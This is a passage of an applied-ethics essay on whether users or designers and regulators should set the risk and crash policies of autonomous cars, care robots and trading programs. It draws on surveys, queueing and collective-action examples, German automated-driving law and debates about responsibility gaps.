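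## What user-level design costs on roads, in care and in markets

Letting users decide can make the total outcome worse. Some users are purely risk averse, like the dispatcher who gives up half a life on average each time she chooses the certain rescue. Others choose settings that protect themselves at someone else's expense. And a setting sensible for one person can cause trouble when thousands choose it, because their machines compete for the same stretch of road or the same nurse.

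The reason matters because it affects whether users would object to a common rule. A cautious dispatcher gains nothing from such a rule, but people who lose more from other users' settings than they gain from their own may want somebody to take the choice away from every user.

### Selfish crash settings

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that owners who can choose their cars' crash settings will end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse than if they had all cooperated.

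*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises an example in which three people are travelling in two cars, and each is equally likely to be in either car. Two are in one car and one is in the other, and the occupants of one car must die. If every car has to minimise deaths, the lone traveller dies. If both cars protect their own occupants, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. That figure follows if each car is equally likely to determine the outcome, since the lone traveller's car would then kill two people half the time.

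The same assumption gives one traveller's risk of dying under each combination of settings:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their own occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Her car protects its own occupants | 17% | 50% |

If hers is the only selfish car, she dies only when she is travelling alone and the other car determines the outcome, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2. If hers is the only car that minimises deaths, she always dies when alone and dies half the time when she has company.

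So the selfish setting lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points whatever the other cars do. But if only she chooses it, it adds an average of a third of a death among the other two travellers. If everyone chooses it, her own risk is 50%, compared with 33% if nobody does.

Some owners would start with the altruistic setting on principle. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Gogoll and Müller expect these owners to switch eventually, once they realise that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller therefore want governments to require one setting for all cars, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

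A traveller who cares only about surviving prefers the smaller chance of dying however cautious she is, so this argument doesn't depend on pure risk aversion. A regulator who bans selfish settings doesn't override the traveller's attitude to risk. The traveller could consistently choose the selfish setting for her own car and vote for the ban.

The harm depends on how many owners are selfish. If a share s of cars protect their own occupants, each crash of this kind kills 1 + s/2 people on average. If three in ten cars do so, the average is 1.15 deaths, compared with 1 if none do and 1.5 if all do, so most of the benefit of cooperation remains.

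The example also leaves out people who aren't in cars. If a car must kill either its only occupant or two pedestrians, anyone who would be the occupant in more than half of such cases is safer with the selfish setting, even if everybody else has it too. Frequent drivers who rarely walk therefore have no self-interested reason to support a ban on that setting to protect pedestrians. Pedestrians don't get to choose a setting, and Bracanović objects that an owner can't presume that somebody on the pavement has agreed to be killed to save the owner.

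### What people would buy

In 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States to test whether people's preferences fit this pattern. *Science* published their paper in 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with notes.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23% supported the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian.

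The third survey asked participants to imagine riding with another person, such as a family member, and to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy different cars. With a family member in the car, the median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. Participants still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. In the fourth survey, participants' comfort with other people's cars sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians matched their rating of how moral this was, but they gave the same program significantly fewer points when asked what they would buy.

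A government requirement could solve this problem, but participants' average support for one stayed below the middle of the scale, even when they imagined that only they would die and ten pedestrians would be saved. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but could also lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

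Participants were rating a product that hardly anyone could buy, and the researchers warned that opinion might change. The scenarios also involved no uncertainty, so the ratings don't show how cautious participants would want a car to be.

Later work has found similar conflicts elsewhere, though not always the same degree of selfishness. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles* (2023), a review, reports that Morita and Managi found broadly similar results in Japan. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and found that their preferences about how to design a car differed significantly from those about which car to buy.

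Other experiments suggest that many owners would not choose the selfish setting. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, most participants programmed their car to save five pedestrians, though their choices depended on how likely the driver and the pedestrians were to be hurt. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier experiment by Frank and colleagues, in which participants who took the passenger's viewpoint were more willing than others to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most still favoured sacrificing the passenger. By contrast, Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

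The wording and the numbers at stake clearly affect the survey answers. If Gogoll and Müller are right that altruistic owners will switch to selfish settings once they feel exploited, a survey taken before the cars are on the road will also understate how selfish the settings become.

### When banning selfish settings costs lives

Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and replacing every human driver with an automated car would prevent 900 of them. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that automation could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose also that ten of the remaining 100 deaths occur in crashes of the kind Gogoll and Müller describe, where selfish settings kill 1.5 people on average instead of one. Banning those settings would save about three lives a year once everyone had an automated car. Each percentage point of adoption would save nine lives a year. The ban would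 therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept more than one driver in 270 from switching to an automated car.

Any required ethical setting could put off some buyers, even one that doesn't ask passengers to sacrifice themselves. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* surveyed people in the UK and Japan. Most Japanese respondents preferred cars that put pedestrians first, while British respondents were divided. A driverless car with no setting specified attracted more potential buyers than a car with any of the required settings. The paper concludes that personal settings may save the most lives, "at least in the first instance", because they would encourage more people to use the cars.

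A regulator who cares only about the total number of deaths across the fleet could therefore have reason to let owners choose their settings instead of imposing a uniform one. The regulator would still be judging the policy by its total effect, and could withdraw the choice once most people had switched, so this would not be the low-level response.

Designers could also avoid the choice between settings. Bracanović defends cars with no rule for choosing one life over another, and Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios instead of swerving. Hölzer also cautions that a system that reduces the number of crashes may shift harm from car occupants to pedestrians and cyclists, a change the total may not show.

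### Speed settings already on sale

Many drivers can already choose how fast their car should drive itself, while few will ever have to choose between killing their passengers and killing pedestrians. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Its driving styles include one called Mad Max. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla describes it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry style.

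Some drivers reported on social media that Tesla's "Mad Max" driver assistance mode could exceed posted speed limits. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information and said that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025).

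European regulators have focused on the setting. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in the EU to approve the system, in April 2026. The version it approved had a "speed offset" that let drivers tell the car to exceed the limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a car going 50% over the limit has 2.25 times as much energy in a crash as one going at the limit.

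The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called on the EU to reject Tesla FSD's speed offset function, arguing in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that it was unlawful. Sweden also opposed EU-wide approval of FSD while it could exceed posted speed limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*.

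Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum offset to 10% in November 2026. The offset will also return to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Ten EU countries had approved the system by then, and EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15. ETSC says in its *Q&A* (2026) that member states may vote on 15 December.

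The new rule divides the decision between regulators and users. Regulators set the range and the default, and a driver who wants to speed has to select that option on every trip. At 10% over the limit, a car has 21% more kinetic energy than at the limit, so the cap removes most of the extra danger while still letting drivers choose to speed.

The harm of a high offset comes mainly from selfishness, because the driver saves time while pedestrians and other drivers bear part of the added risk. Pure risk aversion isn't the cause, since a cautious driver would leave the offset at zero.

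Regulators can't tell how much harm drivers' choices cause without knowing how often cars crash on each setting. In a June 2026 letter to the US regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said that Tesla appeared to have promoted the system with misleading and incomplete statistics, which exposed gaps in the government's own safety data.

Removing the user's control wouldn't by itself prevent speeding. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency is deciding whether to investigate.

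### How cautious drivers can cause a traffic jam

Germany accepted the 10% offset because of its effect on traffic overall, more than on any one driver. According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the country's transport ministry conceded that small excesses can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic. How a car should drive therefore depends partly on how the vehicles around it are driving.

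Borenstein, Herkert and Miller make this point more generally. As Thoma describes their view, designers of self-driving cars should analyse the whole traffic system, because analysing one car in one crash leaves out interactions between cars that can make an important difference to the outcome.

Following distance is a simple example. Suppose owners can set how many seconds their car stays behind the one in front. A five-metre car travelling at 100 km/h takes 0.18 seconds to pass a point, so the number of cars that one lane can carry in an hour is

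3,600 / (gap in seconds + 0.18)

The lane can carry about 2,140 cars an hour with a gap of 1.5 seconds and about 1,650 with a gap of two seconds. If 2,000 cars arrive in an hour, traffic flows freely at the shorter gap. At the longer gap, about 350 cars are still waiting at the end of the hour, and the last of them will wait nearly 13 minutes.

An owner can reasonably choose a two-second gap over one of 1.5 seconds, because it gives her half a second more to avoid a collision and barely delays her. But on a full road, it adds half a second to the journey of every driver queueing behind her. If half the owners choose each gap, the last driver waits about four minutes.

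Each owner's motive is caution, but most of the delay comes from how the cars interact. A common following distance could save everyone time, and owners who dislike queues may want one. Whoever sets it would still have to decide how much safety to give up for a faster journey, and a very short distance could turn one car's mistake into a pile-up.

Fuel use is a similar problem. Thoma describes emissions as a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from using a shared resource but everyone suffers when they all do. An owner who chooses fuel-efficient driving gives up some time and has almost no effect on the climate. If regulators required it in every car, each owner would lose the same time but share in a much larger benefit.

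### When a nursebot should call for help

In the rescue case, each dispatcher has her own team and her choice doesn't affect any other centre, but patients on a hospital ward share nurses. Thoma describes a nursebot that must weigh the chance of saving a life against the use of a human nurse's time, and sees no clear reason why it must be risk neutral.

What the user would set is an alarm threshold, the probability of an emergency at which the nursebot calls. Let C be the cost of a needless call, which is the value of the nurse's time. Let B be the benefit of a timely call, after subtracting that time. If the probability of an emergency is p, calling has an expected value of

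pB − (1 − p)C

compared with zero for not calling. The nursebot should therefore call when

p > C / (B + C)

If a timely call does 19 times as much good as a needless call does harm, the threshold for calling is a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the call is needed. Even this threshold produces many false alarms, since 19 out of 20 calls made at exactly 5% will be needless.

A patient who is purely risk averse would want a lower threshold. For her, a call is like insurance because it replaces the chance of losing 20 units with a certain loss of one. If she squares the probability of avoiding the loss, as Buchak's sample agent does, she wants the nursebot to call when the chance of an emergency is above about 2.5%.

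If nurses always had time to spare, her caution would waste little of it. At a probability of 4%, a call uses one unit of nurse time to prevent an average loss of 0.8 units, so a ten-minute call wastes the equivalent of two minutes. It would be hard to call her unreasonable, especially since her own life is at stake.

### Twenty cautious patients and one nurse

User-level design can do much more harm when the nurse is busy. Suppose one nurse looks after a ward of 20 patients, each with a nursebot, and takes ten minutes on average to answer a call. Calls arrive at random and the nurse answers them in order. The nurse gets three calls an hour if every nursebot uses the 5% threshold, and five if they all use 2.5%.

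The nurse can answer six calls an hour, so in both cases there is enough time to deal with all of them. But calls come in clusters, and a nurse who is nearly always busy has little chance to catch up. If the lengths of the calls vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average wait in hours is

λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

where λ is the number of calls an hour and μ is the number that the nurse can answer. With three calls an hour, the average wait is ten minutes. With five, it is 50 minutes.

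The first patient to switch to the lower threshold raises the average wait by about 40 seconds, while the last raises it by more than five minutes. The two patients are equally cautious, and neither can see the delay she causes.

Suppose that a patient in an emergency needs the nurse within half an hour. The 5% threshold detects 80% of emergencies and the 2.5% threshold detects 90%. One patient's chance of getting help in time then depends on everybody's settings:

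| | Other nursebots call at 5% | Other nursebots call at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Her nursebot calls at 5% | 71% | 42% |
| Her nursebot calls at 2.5% | 79% | 45% |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. The cautious setting gives each patient a better chance whatever the others do, but if they all choose it, each patient's chance falls from 71% to 45%. More emergencies then trigger a call, but fewer get a timely response.

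Some of these patients may be purely risk averse, but most of the harm comes from crowding. Even the most cautious patient should prefer a common threshold of 5%, because it gives her a better chance of getting help. She is therefore more like the driver who would vote to ban the selfish setting than like the dispatcher.

A fixed threshold of 5% isn't ideal either, because C depends on how busy the nurse is. If a needless call would delay help to other patients and this triples C, the risk-neutral threshold rises to 15%. A nursebot that has information only about its own patient can't make this adjustment.

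The hospital could instead let patients keep their cautious settings but have the nurse answer the most urgent calls first. Patients would still control when their nursebots call, but not how soon the nurse comes. If the three calls an hour above the 5% threshold take priority, they wait an average of about 17 minutes instead of 50. They would wait only ten if nobody called at the lower threshold, because the nurse may be busy with a less urgent patient when an urgent call comes in. The other two calls would wait an average of 100 minutes.

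The model leaves out alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to respond more slowly when most alarms are false. Priority rules don't fully solve this problem. If nurses start to ignore calls because so few are urgent, one patient's caution can make them less likely to believe another patient's alarm, as well as slower to respond to it.

### Why financial advisers have to follow the client

In finance, the law often requires something close to the low-level response. Under MiFID II, the EU's investment rules, a firm that recommends investments or manages portfolios must find out how much risk each client is willing to take and how large a loss she can bear, and its recommendations must suit her. The duty still applies when software gives the advice.

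Clients of an automated investment adviser set their own level of risk, usually by answering a questionnaire. The adviser may not put a cautious retiree into a risky fund on the grounds that its clients would be richer on average.

Suppose a client has £10,000 and can choose between two funds. The safe one will gain £300. The risky one is equally likely to gain £2,400 or lose £1,200, so it gains £600 on average. If 1,000 clients choose the safe fund, together they give up £300,000 in expected gains.

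The case for overriding the clients is much weaker than the case for overriding cautious dispatchers, though caution seems to lead to a similar kind of loss in both. Each client bears the cost of her own caution. And if the adviser moved all 1,000 into the same risky fund, they would gain or lose together, with a 50% chance of losing £1.2 million in total.

Even if each client's gains were independent, a good total would not help those who lost £1,200 unless the winners compensated them. A client's caution may also reflect more than a dislike of risk in itself. A retiree who needs her savings to pay the rent would be hurt more by losing £1,200 than she would be helped by gaining it. Risk-tolerance questionnaires don't usually separate these two reasons for caution, and the adviser has good reason to respect both.

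### When trading programs sell together

Suitability rules protect individual clients, but they don't prevent the harm that clients can do to each other when their programs trade in the same market.

Suppose 100 investors each own the same number of shares in a company, priced at £100 a share. Each tells a trading program to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each investor's sale lowers the price by 20p. Bad news then brings the price down to £95.

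If all the investors choose £95 as their limit, all 100 programs sell and the price falls to £75. The average investor sells at about £85 and loses about 15%, although everyone asked for protection against losing more than 5%.

Now suppose the investors' limits are 50p apart, starting at £95. The first program sells and the price falls to £94.80. The next program's limit is £94.50, so it doesn't sell and the price stops falling. But if the limits are only 10p apart, each sale triggers the next and the price again falls to £75. Differences between investors prevent a crash only if their limits are further apart than the amount each sale lowers the price.

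A default setting can remove much of this protection. If half the investors accept a suggested limit of £95, their sales alone bring the price down to £85, which triggers every other program with a limit above £85.

In the 1980s, some large American funds used such a strategy, called "portfolio insurance", which automatically sold as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than 20% in a day, and a presidential task force concluded that this mechanical selling had contributed to the crash. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make trading more correlated and amplify stress in markets.

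As on the ward, caution contributes to the damage, but the interaction between the programs causes most of it. If only one investor sells at £95, she gets the protection she wanted. She loses it only because others asked for the same protection, so she might well support a rule that prevents them all from selling at once.

Replacing the investors' own settings with one program for everybody could make the problem worse, because every copy would have the same limit. Risk-neutral programs would not sell just to avoid risk, but they would still tend to buy and sell together if they made the same forecasts from the same data.

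Thoma's argument for risk neutrality doesn't apply directly here, because each sale in a market changes the price the next investor gets. A regulator can also require programs to behave differently. A regulator who judged the policy by its total effect might spread out the limits or pause trading after a sharp fall. Suitability rules may already provide some of the necessary variety, since clients with different attitudes to risk hold different investments and sell at different times.

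## Problems with leaving the decision to designers and regulators

Many car owners would be glad to have a regulator ban selfish crash settings, even though the ban takes away a choice. But under the high-level response, designers and regulators also decide in the rescue case, where one centre's choice has no effect on any other and a cautious dispatcher gives up control for nothing in return.

### Living with the machine's choices

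A rescue computer that always tries to save three people, rather than saving one for certain, will often save nobody. It fails in about half of rescues when the chance of saving three is 50%, and in about two-thirds when it is 34%. If a dispatcher sees two accidents of the 34% kind in her career, there is a 44% chance that both attempts fail, and she never meets the people the same policy saves at other centres.

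In her seminar talk, Thoma distinguished this from cases where a machine makes better decisions than a human. A driver can welcome a car that brakes sooner than he would have. But if a dispatcher would have chosen Accident 1 even with time to think, the computer isn't correcting a mistake when it chooses differently.

The objection is stronger when the user's own life is at stake. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which wrote rules for self-driving cars at the request of Germany's transport minister, describes a driver on a hillside road with children playing ahead. He can drive off a cliff and die, or keep going and risk killing the children. In an automated car, the programmer makes this choice for him. The Commission worried that even if the programmer chooses correctly, the decision is "external", because someone else has settled whether he dies.

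Defenders of the high-level response can reply that people also have considered judgements about policies. A dispatcher who prefers Accident 1 today might still choose the risky policy for a hundred rescues, in which case the computer follows one of her judgements while overriding another. This won't satisfy a dispatcher who thinks that accidents elsewhere are not hers to decide. But if the designers publish the results from every centre, she will learn about the computer's successes too and may find its failures easier to bear, though the results would be less comfort to the driver on the hillside.

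### Control over choices that people used to make separately

The high-level response gives firms or governments power over decisions that thousands of people used to make independently. Thoma calls this "a significant restructuring of our moral landscape". In the talk, she summed up the worry as the thought that Google shouldn't be deciding these things.

A firm that is allowed to set how artificial agents decide could use that power for a purpose other than the one that justified it. Suppose a regulator lets a carmaker set how its cars weigh risks, because a common policy saves lives. The carmaker could later change the weights in every car with a software update, perhaps to shorten journeys, and owners might not notice. Nobody could change every driver's choices at once when drivers made these choices themselves.

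A common reply is that the law already limits individual choice. Speed limits and drink-driving laws restrict drivers to protect other people, and few drivers think these laws take away a decision that is rightfully theirs. Thoma points out, however, that legislators have never controlled in detail what a driver does in an emergency, and that drivers would let the state manage their driving only up to a point.

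This shows that the control is new, but not that drivers were entitled to be free of it. Such control is often newest where individuals had the least real choice. Drivers made these split-second choices because nobody else could, and a driver who swerves in panic has hardly made a decision that a programmer could take from her. The dispatcher has more to lose because she has time to think, but that time also means her employer could always have given her written instructions about which accident to choose.

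Programming a machine still differs from giving a person instructions. A dispatcher can break a rule that doesn't fit the case and explain herself afterwards. The Commission notes that a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully in Germany, but that a court looking back at the circumstances might not find him culpable. A programmer has to decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances.

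### One attitude to risk for everybody

The risk-neutral policy suits some dispatchers better than others. Those who would have gambled anyway get what they want, while cautious ones have to follow an attitude to risk that they could reasonably reject.

However, letting dispatchers choose imposes the dispatcher's attitude to risk on accident victims, who can't choose their dispatcher. Whether a team comes to them would depend on who was on duty. The victims might have picked the policy that overrides the dispatcher, since people who are equally likely to be any of the four victims are safer if the computer gambles.

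This reply doesn't work when the user alone bears the risk. The Commission accepts care robots that lay out a patient's medicine, but not ones that force her to take it for her own good. A designer would need a better justification for fixing how much risk a patient may take with her own treatment than for fixing how a rescue computer treats strangers.

### Which designer or regulator should decide

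Designers, distributors and regulators can all control many choices at once, but they have different aims. A carmaker needs buyers, and the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that buyers want cars that protect their passengers. A carmaker may therefore have reason to sell such cars even if they kill more people overall. A distributor, such as a company that runs robotaxis, may care more about quick journeys. A regulator is supposed to protect pedestrians too, but it may be overcautious if the public blames it more for deaths its rules cause than for deaths it fails to prevent.

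Designers and regulators also have different information. A carmaker usually knows most about its own cars, while a regulator can compare several makers if they share their data. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), now helps with this by requiring owners of driverless cars to store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned lane changes. The federal vehicle authority can demand the data when it needs them to monitor safety.

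A national regulator usually controls more cases than a single firm, so it can be nearly sure of a better total sooner.

Regulators don't always control more cases than designers do. A global carmaker, for example, may control more than the government of a small country. Controlling more cases also doesn't give anyone a right to decide. If it did, a firm could gain moral authority by buying its competitors.

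Sometimes two institutions claim the right to make the same decision. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused and that Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March.

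Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case.

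Both sides wanted a rule that covered many uses. Anthropic's limits would have applied to all of the department's use of Claude, and Hegseth wanted the "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts generally. The appeals court decided whether the department could lawfully exclude Claude, not whether Anthropic's limits were right.

### How an institution could earn the authority

Designers and regulators deciding for people who disagree need a procedure that those people have reason to accept. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) describes three kinds of solution: moral, compromise and epistemic.

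A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, ideally one that everyone accepts or would accept under fair conditions. For example, people could ask which rule they would choose if they didn't know who they would be. They might choose a ban on selfish crash settings, at least if each of them would be safer under it.

Robinson warns that people can disagree about what they would choose under such conditions, and about how much those choices should matter. A dispatcher could accept that the accident victims would have chosen the gamble and still deny that this settles what her computer should do. Robinson therefore treats the search for agreement as a first step, after which some disagreement will often have to be resolved in another way.

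A compromise solution seeks a fair way to combine people's actual views, for instance by voting. Suppose five voters each state how high the chance of saving three people must be before the computer should give up a certain rescue of one. Their answers are 34%, 40%, 45%, 58% and 80%. If the computer uses the middle answer, 45%, it tries to save the three when the chance is 50% but saves the one when it is 34%. No other threshold could beat 45% in a majority vote, as long as each voter prefers thresholds closer to her own.

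However, the result depends on which question is on the ballot. Voters who choose 45% for a single accident might choose 35% for a policy that covers thousands. Thoma similarly argues that parties to a negotiation can't reach an answer until they have settled which decision they are negotiating about. Public deliberation could help by showing voters both versions of the question and describing outcomes as deaths as well as lives saved. But whoever worded the ballot would still settle much of the moral proxy problem.

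An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence about what is true. This makes sense for factual questions, such as how likely a rescue attempt is to succeed. It is less suitable for attitudes to risk, because if several attitudes are reasonable, there is no single correct one to discover by voting.

### What the German rules settle

Germany used both an expert commission and its parliament to set rules for automated driving. The commission had 14 members, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, and a former constitutional court judge chaired it. Two members worked for carmakers and another was president of a motoring club, but none held a post at an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017, and the cabinet adopted a plan to implement them, according to Traffic Technology Today. In 2021 parliament wrote some of them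 into the Road Traffic Act.

| Question | Commission's rules | Road Traffic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Should the car protect people before property? | Yes | Yes, human life has the highest priority |
| May it consider age, sex or disability? | No | No, it may not weigh lives by personal characteristics |
| May it kill one person to save several? | Not by offsetting lives, though general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" | Does not address this |
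| May it sacrifice people who aren't involved in creating the traffic risk? | No | Does not address this |
| How cautious should it be about uncertain harm to people? | Does not address this | Does not address this |

A 2022 decree partly settles the question about sacrificing uninvolved people. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people, the decree forbids its software from giving those people less protection than the occupants. This rules out the egoist setting on Contissa and colleagues' dial for any car the decree covers.

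The Commission struggled most with how to treat the number of victims. It thought a program that minimises victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally, because the program would then have been in everyone's interests beforehand, including those it later harmed. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Yet it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger.

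Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it plausible that the Act reflects the objection to offsetting lives, but they want this stated clearly. They add that the Act doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or someone crossing legally may take the jaywalker's conduct into account. Lütge, who was a member of the Commission, and his colleagues think the public sector, rather than companies, should decide how many people a car may hit to spare others.

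### What the German rules leave open about risk

Neither set of rules determines what the car should do in Changing Lanes. The Act requires a system designed to avoid and reduce harm. Changing lanes makes a death less likely, but staying in lane ensures that no more than one person can die. A manufacturer could plausibly describe either choice as reducing harm.

The rule about uninvolved people may favour changing lanes, because the person at the roadside isn't creating a traffic risk and the people in the other car are. But exposing someone to a 0.3% risk of death hardly counts as sacrificing them, and the Commission doesn't say how likely a death has to be before the rule applies.

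The condition that a program must reduce everyone's risk equally is also hard to meet. If one of the three people in danger has only a 10% chance of being the one at the roadside, her risk of death rises from 0.03% to 0.09% when the car changes lanes. The condition is easier to meet if it applies to the car's software as a whole, which could make everyone safer even if one of its rules makes some people less safe. But the software would rarely make everyone safer by the same amount.

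Putting human life before property raises a similar problem. Suppose a car can avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of killing somebody by wrecking a parked car worth €20,000. If life has priority however small the danger, the car must do so. A fleet that always did this would destroy, on average, €2 billion of property for each life it saved. If some dangers are too small to count, somebody has to decide which ones, because the Act sets no threshold.

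Where the state's regulations for cars don't address risk, manufacturers still have to put some number for it into the software. The companies that write the code therefore make the decision.

### When a fixed rule doesn't fit the situation

The Commission knew that its rule about property could hurt many more people than it protected. A car that hits an object to avoid injuring a person might cut off a city's electricity or cause a road tanker to spill oil. The Commission adopted the rule anyway because cars could not yet predict such consequences and a simple rule would prevent the most harm in most cases.

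If the rule saves one life in each of 999 crashes and causes 50 deaths in the thousandth, it is far better than no rule. But a human driver who notices the tanker can make an exception, while software that classifies it only as property will hit it every time.

The Act allows exceptions when there is time to make them. Under the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely and suggest a manoeuvre to a human supervisor. For example, if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, the car could ask to cross a solid white line, and the supervisor could allow it. The car must refuse any manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor that would endanger people.

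When there is time, a human supervisor still judges the individual case, but this is impossible in the second before a crash, when the car has to follow its program even if its designers never thought of the situation.

For this reason the Commission wanted an independent public agency to study accidents involving automated vehicles and learn from them. If a car hit a tanker, the agency could recommend a change to the software in every car. A driver who made the right exception would have prevented that one crash, but other drivers would probably have learned nothing from it.

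## Who answers for the harm

Updating the software in every car after a crash may prevent another, but somebody still has to answer for the harm already done. In February 2016 a Google self-driving car collided with a bus, and in May a Tesla on "autopilot" hit the side of a lorry in a fatal accident. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Google accepted partial responsibility, while Tesla emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Both companies promised to update their software, so Tesla took on the job of changing the car's behaviour even though it thought the driver should answer for it.

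### The responsibility gap

People are normally responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no human meets these conditions well enough to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow argued that neither the programmer nor the commander fully determines what such a weapon does, and that nobody can punish the weapon because it can't suffer.

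Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, examines the two conditions separately for users and designers. In one of her examples, Jacinta is riding in her self-driving car. Trees cast striped shadows across the road, and the sensors are slow to detect a child who runs out. The car prompts Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and it injures the child.

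Jacinta has some control, since she sent the car onto that road. But its choices reflect her reasons only as far as the designers built them in. She could take the wheel in principle, though not quickly enough to help. She also knows little about how the car works, so if she intervened, she might cause a crash that it would have avoided.

Users of autonomous cars may not realistically be able to prevent crashes by watching the road more carefully. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite German figures showing that cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, or one every 97 years or so for someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year. Few people could stay alert for such a rare event with nothing else to do. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that users have a duty to intervene as long as intervening still prevents accidents,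 but they think blaming a user for inattention when she never had a real chance to act is a form of defamation.

Designers have a different kind of control, because they decide how the car behaves on the road. But software that learns from data can pick up rules nobody wrote. Porter imagines a care-home robot that wrenches a resident's shoulders because he phrases a request unusually while a lawnmower is running outside. No designer intended it to respond to that combination. Engineers call the difference between what designers want and what they can specify the "semantic gap", and testing can't close it completely, because nobody can anticipate every situation.

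The gap is much narrower in Thoma's cases. If designers make 100,000 cars change lanes, they don't know who will die, but they expect about 200 deaths. They chose the rule and foresaw the harm, so they meet both conditions better than any owner does. The difficulty is deciding who can fairly answer for an expected harm.

### Fairness to users and to designers

Thoma considers an argument for the low-level response that starts from the responsibility gap. Suppose the only way to avoid a gap is to hold users responsible. It seems unfair to make them answer for choices they had no part in designing and that make sense only when many such choices are considered together. On this argument, the machine should therefore choose in a way that a user could defend.

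This argument depends on the claim that only users can plausibly answer for the harm. Laws do sometimes hold users responsible. Thoma mentions that German law makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking sensors. But designers who foresee the total harm could plausibly answer for it too.

Thoma thinks there is also something unfair about holding designers responsible for the extra deaths if they make cars imitate cautious drivers, since they were only following the drivers' judgement. She suggests that anyone who must answer for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own standpoint. When the drivers' and designers' framings lead to different designs, no design can satisfy both claims.

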